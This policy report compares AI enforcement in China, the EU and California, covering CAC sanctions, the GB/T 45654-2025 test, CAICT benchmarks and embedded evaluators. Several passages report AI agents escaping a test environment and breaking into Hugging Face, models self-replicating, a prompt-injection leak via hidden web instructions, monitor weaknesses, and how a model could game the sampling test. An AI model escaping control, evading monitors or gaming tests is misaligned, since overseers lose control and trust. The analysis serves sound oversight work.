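Many of the CAC's sanctions come from campaigns lasting several months, in which local offices look for the same kinds of breach at the same time. One such campaign, against AI misuse, began in April 2026. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Their targets included models that companies had not filed, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. They also had nine open-source datasets taken down.

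On 2 September the CAC reported the removal of more than 5.61 million pieces of content and action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These figures must cover only the second phase, because officials had already removed more than six million pieces in the first.

Regulators treated the leading chatbot companies leniently. They told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie to check their own services for content harmful to minors, according to Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). In July the CAC had mentioned DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax only as examples of companies improving their controls.

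### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC opened its most serious known investigation of leading AI developers. Anthropic had published a report on 10 September accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly forwarding customers' questions to its Claude models and collecting the answers. Companies can use such answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The CAC summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), which summarises The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

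CAC staff went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) that officials feared sensitive military, police and business data had reached an American company. The CAC had not decided on a penalty by 22 September, and no outcome had become public by early December.

The CAC focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek, although Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million of the about 190 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted, or almost 80%. Moonshot had about 23 million and DeepSeek about 12 million. A journalist who broke the story explained that the CAC focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. If the CAC was mainly worried about leaked secrets, what users had typed mattered more than the number of exchanges.

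### No known sanction for catastrophic risk

The published sanctions concerned labels, content, security assessments, filing and marketing. None concerned a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot involves national security, but the danger is that data leaked, not that a model might do something catastrophic.

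During its campaign, the CAC favourably mentioned MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. This suggests that officials care about cyber misuse, but they did not report punishing any company for failing to prevent it.

The CAC may have privately pressured a developer over such risks, in an interview or during filing. If so, other companies could not learn from the case what the CAC expects, and outsiders could not tell whether the developer had made its model safer.

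### Whether broad discretion makes enforcement strong

The speed of the DeepSeek and Moonshot investigation is the best evidence that China's administrative sanctions work. Within 12 days of Anthropic's report, the CAC had summoned seven companies and questioned staff at two of them. California's attorney general, by contrast, spent 47 days trying to get answers from OpenAI by subpoena before suing. Vague rules also make it hard for a Chinese company to find a loophole, and personal penalties give managers a reason to care about a breach even when the company can easily afford the fine.

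But broad discretion also lets the CAC treat a company leniently without explaining why. Small companies lost their services or received formal warnings, while most big developers were told to carry out self-checks. ByteDance was an exception, but the announced measures against it were limited to warnings and correction orders. The big developers may simply have complied better. Outsiders cannot compare how the CAC treated similar breaches because it omits many companies' names and most penalty amounts.

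A campaign total of 14,000 products could include a widely used chatbot and thousands of tiny apps that hardly anyone had opened. The CAC did not report how many of the products ran on unfiled models or how many companies paid a fine.

Chinese enforcement is probably strong enough that a developer would quickly obey a direct order. It is much less clear that enforcement makes developers careful about risks officials have not yet raised, because companies learn from published cases which breaches matter. The Ministry of Public Security's inspections support this doubt. On 6 December 2026, its cybersecurity bureau reported that most operators still focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and could not show that they controlled how models' outputs and data were used.

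## CAICT, TC260 and China's new AI safety bodies

The CAC gets much of its technical judgement about AI from other organisations. The standards committee TC260 writes the test for generative AI services that companies file with the CAC. CAICT and other institutes under the industry ministry evaluate models, and a few laboratories study the most serious risks.

There is no known public figure for how many of their staff test AI models or what the testing costs. Their staffing therefore can't be compared directly with the 40 or so people in the EU's AI Safety unit, although China probably has many more people doing some of this work.

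### TC260 and its members

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the CAC has great influence over it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an organisation under the CAC. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, gave an opening address at TC260's plenary meeting in March 2026, according to an agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao* shows that one man previously served as vice-chairman of TC260, chief engineer of the CAC and head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau at the same time.

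Every national standards committee in China must have at least 25 members, drawn from producers, users, consumers and public bodies. Candidates need five years' experience in the field, usually a senior professional title, and their employer's consent, according to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*. Members keep their jobs, so a member may work for a company that has to follow the standards. Many more people take part in the working groups. SESEC reported that more than 900 Chinese participants and over 30 international experts attended TC260's meetings in September 2025.

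TC260 created a working group specifically for AI safety on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing did most of this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team CNCERT, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

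Zhou told the group at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were mostly about products already in use, such as agents and human-like chatbots, and about protecting personal data.

### From draft to national standard

TC260's main standard for generative AI is GB/T 45654-2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, so a company does not break the law just by departing from it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number from the CAC.

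The standard took about 20 months to go from a first version to a national standard in force:

1. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on generative AI safety, which became the basis for the standard.
2. In May 2024, it released a draft.
3. A drafting group of 41 organisations produced the final text. By a count of the names, 23 were companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The others were mostly universities and state institutes.
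4. Two state agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, issued the standard on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November.

The final text covers matters such as personal information and copyrighted works in training data in much more detail than the draft, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

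### The test for generative AI services

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

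A company that follows the standard tests its service in this order:

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, it must not use the source. After collecting the data, it samples again and applies the same limit.
2. It filters all the training data and then checks samples of what remains, once by hand and once with software.
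3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates these question banks every month.
4. It puts a random selection of the questions to the model and counts the unacceptable answers and the refusals.

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
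| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by putting a good filter on a bad model. It also cannot pass by training a chatbot to refuse every political question, because the questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

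Under the standard, the company can run the whole test itself, without an independent tester. Regulators and outside testing institutions can use the standard as a reference. The company has to reassess the model in-house after an important update.

The main text of the standard contains only some of these numbers, including the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate. The sample sizes, question banks and refusal rates are in an appendix, which State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) marks as informative. A company could therefore argue that another method was just as good, though few would want to dispute this with the CAC.

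### How a dangerous model could pass

The pass rates are averages over many risks. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions, 50 of them about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5%.

The same model could pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. The model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample. But the CAC could object, because the main text requires a model to refuse all obviously extreme questions.

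Sampling also tends to miss training data that is rare but dangerous. If one document in a million contained instructions for making a weapon, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including it. The software check covers far more data, but it would find the document only if the check had been designed to look for such instructions.

Another weakness is that the company writes its own questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but does not clearly require them to keep a separate set for the final assessment. A model trained on the test questions could score very well without being much safer.

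More importantly for frontier models, none of the 31 risks concerns a model's capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Some answers about weapons would count as harmful content, but a tester following the standard would not measure how much the model knew or whether it could act on that knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at hacking, for instance, would not have lowered its score.

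The standard is still useful for its main purpose, controlling what chatbots tell the public. It gives companies exact targets, whereas California's SB 53 lets each developer decide what to test.

### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and tests models for companies that sign up. For the 2026 round, companies could register models for testing in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

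In July 2025, CAICT published the results of safety tests on 15 models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It sorted them into four grades:

| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were in the two worst grades. These results show that CAICT is willing to publish unflattering findings about China's leading developers, but it generally withholds the models' names, so customers could not use the results to avoid the riskiest models.

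CAICT's November 2025 research report described other problems. When testers tried to trick one Chinese reasoning model, its rate of harmful answers rose by 200%. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive content in 6% of the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, where a filter that checked only final answers would have missed it.

AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, had found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank considered loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. That judgement looks much too relaxed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

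CAICT had by then widened its own tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added tests for agents, for use in industries such as energy and finance, and for "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In the first results of 2026, agents that run on a user's own device rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the other frontier risks.

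Another institute under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is building its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654-2025, which the centre helped draft. It will therefore probably repeat much of the existing test and add automated attacks on the model.

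### Safety commitments by Chinese companies

CAICT also works with the AI Industry Alliance, which helps it persuade companies to take part in evaluations. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments through the alliance, promising among other things to set up safety teams and red-team their models. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agent safety.

These promises resemble the safety frameworks that American developers publish, but China has no equivalent of SB 53's penalty for breaking them. CAICT can test a company's models, withhold a certificate and encourage the company to keep its promises. If the company still did nothing, CAICT would have to leave any punishment to a regulator.

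### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association first appeared publicly in Paris in February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit. Other countries' AI safety institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the new association as China's attempt to gain a place in international discussions of AI safety.

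Several groups had wanted to become China's safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai during 2024, and some websites purported to represent a national institute. According to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the network structure allowed the government to avoid choosing one group over the others.

CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which mostly supports industry and may be there to represent developers' interests.

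The association uses a phone number and address at Tsinghua, and it had no formal secretariat in mid-2025. It is not known to have its own staff or budget, but the people behind it are influential. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would "be eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is not listed on the association's website but seems to be closely involved.

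CnAISDA has mainly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that the conference also gave the association a chance to meet its foreign counterparts. At the same event, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which could eventually take over some of CnAISDA's diplomatic work.

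CnAISDA therefore differs from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would do so itself, and it is not known to have published an evaluation since. They think the government supports it mainly because China wants to take part in international discussions. It could still help in a crisis, because foreign institutes now have a Chinese body to contact.

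### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The most serious Chinese research on frontier risks comes from laboratories and universities. In a December 2024 experiment at Fudan University, researchers connected two models to software tools and told them to make working copies of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 50%. The models already had access to their own weights, which made the task far easier than escaping from a well-protected company network. But the experiment showed that models much weaker than today's could carry out all the steps of copying themselves without help.

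Two of the Fudan researchers, Pan Xudong and Yang Min, are listed as drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, so a lack of experts does not explain why the standard has no test for self-copying. Timing partly explains the omission, since TC260 had released its draft seven months before the experiment.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a larger set of models in July 2025 for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each, it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for risks it considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks.

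Those results are now well out of date. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform for frontier risks, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

Beijing has its own safety institute, Beijing-AISI, which works for the city rather than the whole country. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The institute appears to test Chinese models for safety. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of Chinese safety evaluations are sometimes unclear.

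### How expert advice reaches the CAC

The CAC's best source of technical advice is TC260, whose work it guides directly. On 14 September 2026 the committee published a new edition of its general guidance on AI risks. It prepared the document with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC therefore has some technical staff of its own, though it is unclear how many understand frontier models.

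Warnings from scientists have influenced this guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for vigilance over self-improving AI, in case it develops beyond what humans can predict and control, and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Concordia AI reported the same month that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology.

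The framework is only guidance, so a company cannot be fined for ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC was using TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence while avoiding new binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the previous edition might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. If so, binding tests for dangerous capabilities may come, but GB/T 45654-2025 took 20 months, and frontier models change a lot in that time.

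The technical bodies can act much faster when the problem is familiar. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. TC260 soon drafted a guide to using it safely, and researchers from CAICT and two universities found a vulnerability and published a fix. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for agents and wants to complete six of them within one or two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

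OpenClaw mostly raised ordinary cybersecurity problems, with which these organisations have long experience. They have not yet shown that they could respond as quickly to a model with a dangerous new ability, which they would first have to discover. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, has said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. The rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", ChinAI reports.

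CAICT's findings reach the CAC less directly because the institute answers to another ministry. The new TC260 working group should help, since it brings CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory into a committee that the CAC guides. So far, the effect on enforcement is hard to detect. CAICT rated two coding models as high risk in July 2025, but the CAC is not known to have taken action over them.

### The testers' independence

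Chinese testers are often close to the companies whose models they test. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped write the standard they use to assess their own services. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI both train and test models. Ant Group, which tested DeepSeek's R1 with CAICT, is an affiliate of Alibaba, one of DeepSeek's main competitors.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the people who know most about frontier models usually work for developers, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. With 41 organisations in the drafting group, no single company could easily have written the rules to suit itself, but the companies shared an interest in a test that most of them could pass. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, admits only people who are independent of AI developers.

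CAICT is probably the most independent of the major testers, because it belongs to the state and does not compete with developers. But its ministry is also responsible for growing the industry. Its tests are voluntary, so it has a reason not to scare companies away, which may be why it rarely names the models that do badly.

### What outsiders can check

Normally, only the government and the company see the test results behind a filing number. The public list of filed services does not include the scores, the questions or how many attempts a company needed.

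Developers themselves disclose little. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and just nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine is very few for more than five years of releases, although the total probably includes many minor versions and old models that posed little danger, so the percentage makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them.

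Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign institute can run its own tests on them without asking permission. It can also remove the safeguards to find out what a model is capable of, which it could not do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

Publishing the weights also makes a late discovery more serious, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track where they spread. They have proposed a permanent centre where regulators, companies and safety experts would assess these models together.

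## One developer and one incident under all three systems

A hypothetical developer offers its models in the EU, California and mainland China. Its worldwide annual turnover is €40 billion, or about €110 million a day and €4.6 million an hour.

### The maximum penalties compared

The table shows each maximum penalty as a share of the developer's turnover and as the time the developer takes to earn that much revenue. The currency conversions assume $1.15 to the euro and use about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the October rate in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

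| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (€870,000) | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| SB 53, 34 violations | $34 million (€30 million) | 0.07% | 6.5 hours |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, one breach | RMB 10 million (€1.3 million) | 0.003% | 17 minutes |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | €2 billion | 5% | 18 days |

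The total penalty under SB 53 is $1 million times the number of violations. In the earlier example of a skipped test, a late report and three false claims, the higher count is 34 violations, or $34 million. A court would have to find 1,380 violations for the total to reach the EU's maximum. A single late document would produce that many only if it were almost four years late and each day counted as a separate violation.

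California's Unfair Competition Law could produce a larger total, although its maximum is $2,500 per violation. Matching the EU's maximum would take 552,000 violations, which is conceivable if a company misled millions of customers.

The highest figure in the table is China's, but it applies only to serious misuse of personal information, and only if "turnover" in the law refers to worldwide turnover. If it refers to turnover in China, and the developer earns a tenth of its revenue there, the maximum falls to €200 million, or just under two days' worldwide revenue.

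### A break-in during internal testing

Now suppose the developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Its agents escape from the test environment, break into a software company and copy some files. Nobody is hurt. To compare the laws fairly, assume for each one that the developer and the software company are both in its jurisdiction.

| Question | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
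| Who would learn of it, and how soon? | The AI Office, within days if the developer volunteers a report | Cal OES, whenever someone volunteers a report | The CAC, within hours if the victim must report a serious incident |
| Who could demand records? | The Commission, which can fine a developer for refusing | The attorney general, who needs a court if the developer refuses | The CAC and the police |
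| Who could test the model? | The AI Office, but probably only after release | No agency, though a court could appoint an expert | No agency has a clear power before release |
| Who could order testing stopped? | Nobody clearly could before release | A judge | The AI rules give no clear power, but the developer would probably obey the CAC |
| Who would decide the penalty? | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | A judge | The CAC, subject to review or a lawsuit |

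China could learn of the break-in first because the duty to report falls on the victim as well. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most companies four hours to report a cybersecurity incident on their own networks if it is serious enough. The report goes to the local office of the CAC, which also regulates AI.

In the EU, a victim covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive must send a first warning to a national authority within 24 hours. Somebody there would then have to realise that an AI agent was responsible and tell the AI Office. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk, but this developer could argue that an unreleased model is outside the law.

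A quick report from the victim may not identify the developer. Hugging Face announced the July attack without knowing whose model was behind it. In all three systems, officials might know about the break-in for days before they knew which company to question.

California's attorney general would start late but could eventually get the strongest order. Once the state sues, a judge can stop or restrict testing, whether or not the model is on the market. In China, the CAC might get the same result in an afternoon with a phone call, though the public might never hear about it.

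The maximum penalties are a poor guide to what this developer would pay. The Commission might not be able to fine it. SB 53 would probably not require it to report the incident, so it would face no penalty for not reporting. In China, the fine for an ordinary failure to secure a network is at most RMB 50,000, which equals five seconds of this developer's revenue.

If the model had already been on the market, the AI Office could test it and the Commission could seek a fine for poor risk assessment. If the agents had injured someone, the developer would have had to report the incident to Cal OES.

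### How detection changes the expected penalty

A simple model of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968, multiplies the size of a penalty by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = *p* × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the breach, and *F* is the penalty. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

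Suppose the developer would save €60 million by skipping some safety work before a release. If it expected the EU's maximum fine, it would do the work as long as *p* was above 5% (60 ÷ 1,200). A single SB 53 penalty or the top fine under China's Cybersecurity Law would be too small to change its decision even if detection were certain.

The number of technical staff affects *p*. Suppose developers commit 20 breaches a year that only a full investigation can reveal. Each investigation occupies ten specialists for six months, and half of the investigations produce enough evidence for a fine. These numbers are invented, but they allow a rough calculation:

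| Specialists on investigations | Investigations a year | Chance of a fine for each breach | Expected penalty if the fine is €1.2 billion | Expected penalty if the fine is €300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5% | €60 million | €15 million |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | €120 million | €30 million |
| 40 | 8 | 20% | €240 million | €60 million |

The AI Safety unit has about 40 people. If half of them were busy with routine supervision and the Commission typically imposed a quarter of the maximum penalty, the expected penalty would be €30 million. The developer would save twice that by breaking the rule. Every specialist in the unit would have to work on investigations for the expected penalty to equal the saving.

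A small staff can therefore remove most of the deterrent effect of a high maximum fine. The EU's penalties are still stronger than California's, because even €30 million is about 34 times the penalty for one SB 53 violation that the state is certain to detect.

More specialists would not help if the law did not cover the conduct. For the unreleased model in the example, the Commission would also have to persuade the Court of Justice that the AI Act applies. If it had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the expected penalty would fall from €30 million to €6 million.

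The calculation also assumes that only the regulator's staff can discover a breach. Victims, whistleblowers and journalists can raise *p* with little effort from the regulator, and a tip that names the right model and week could save its specialists months of searching.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Losing access to a market can cost a developer more than a fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing all its models there for 55 days would cost it revenue equal to the maximum fine. If it earned a tenth in China, a three-hour suspension there would cost more than the top fine under the Cybersecurity Law. The cost of an injunction in California is harder to estimate, but it could easily exceed SB 53's penalties.

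Reputation can matter even more for a company that needs investors. IT之家 reported that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing in 2026 at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that its presentation to investors dealt at length with safety. A 0.1% fall in a $2 trillion valuation would be $2 billion, more than the hypothetical developer's maximum EU fine. But investors can react only to incidents they hear about, so reputational damage also depends on detection.

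The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager who skips a test to meet a deadline may have changed jobs by the time a regulator fines the company. China addresses this with personal penalties, whereas the EU's fines for model developers and SB 53's penalties fall on the company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators now have access to some internal models and records that regulators would struggle to get. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside auditors inside leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

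Anthropic began with METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the July attack. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a METR team has "employee-like access" to the company. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

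Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and cannot veto its reports. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows how much a redaction can remove. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

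METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work had started in August, so older terms may have applied.

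A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial secrets can justify not publishing evidence but not withholding it from Parliament.

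The European Commission would be in a stronger position if it needed the same evidence to check whether Anthropic was complying with the AI Act. It could demand the evidence under Article 91, which has no exception for trade secrets, and fine the company for refusing.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships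 over time.

Apollo has the longest assignment with published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and will publish two reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee could therefore tell Apollo about a serious problem that Apollo could not make public.

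Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' unedited reasoning. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that one of these models was trying to escape, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

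METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

| Outsider | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
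| AI Office | Records, and released models with up to employee-level access | Its findings, without business secrets | Answers and access, under threat of a fine |
| California attorney general | Records obtained by subpoena or in a lawsuit | Most of what the office files in court | Records and testimony, through a court |
| CAC | Records and staff at a company's offices | Whatever it chooses | Cooperation, under threat of sanctions |
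| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Its conclusions, with redactions | Nothing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results on released models, with redactions | Nothing |

The private evaluators' main advantage is that they can study a model before its release. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for embedded evaluators, and the same limitation applies to any regulator that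 has to wait for a model's release.

Good access can also make up for a small team. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, METR reports. But they had OpenAI's cooperation and did not have to prove a breach in court. A regulator investigating a company that resisted would need more people.

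Developers can also refuse access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed material, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Even a well-staffed government institute needs the developer's consent if it has no legal power. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute in September.

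Delayed publication is another weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for evidence that the company broke a promise, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

Regulators could also hire private evaluators for their expertise. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than the €46.5 million budget reported for the AI Office in 2025. But its staff presumably cannot pass on what they learn in confidence at Anthropic or OpenAI. Before appointing METR to evaluate either company's models, the Commission would have to review METR's recent contracts with developers and decide whether it was independent enough.
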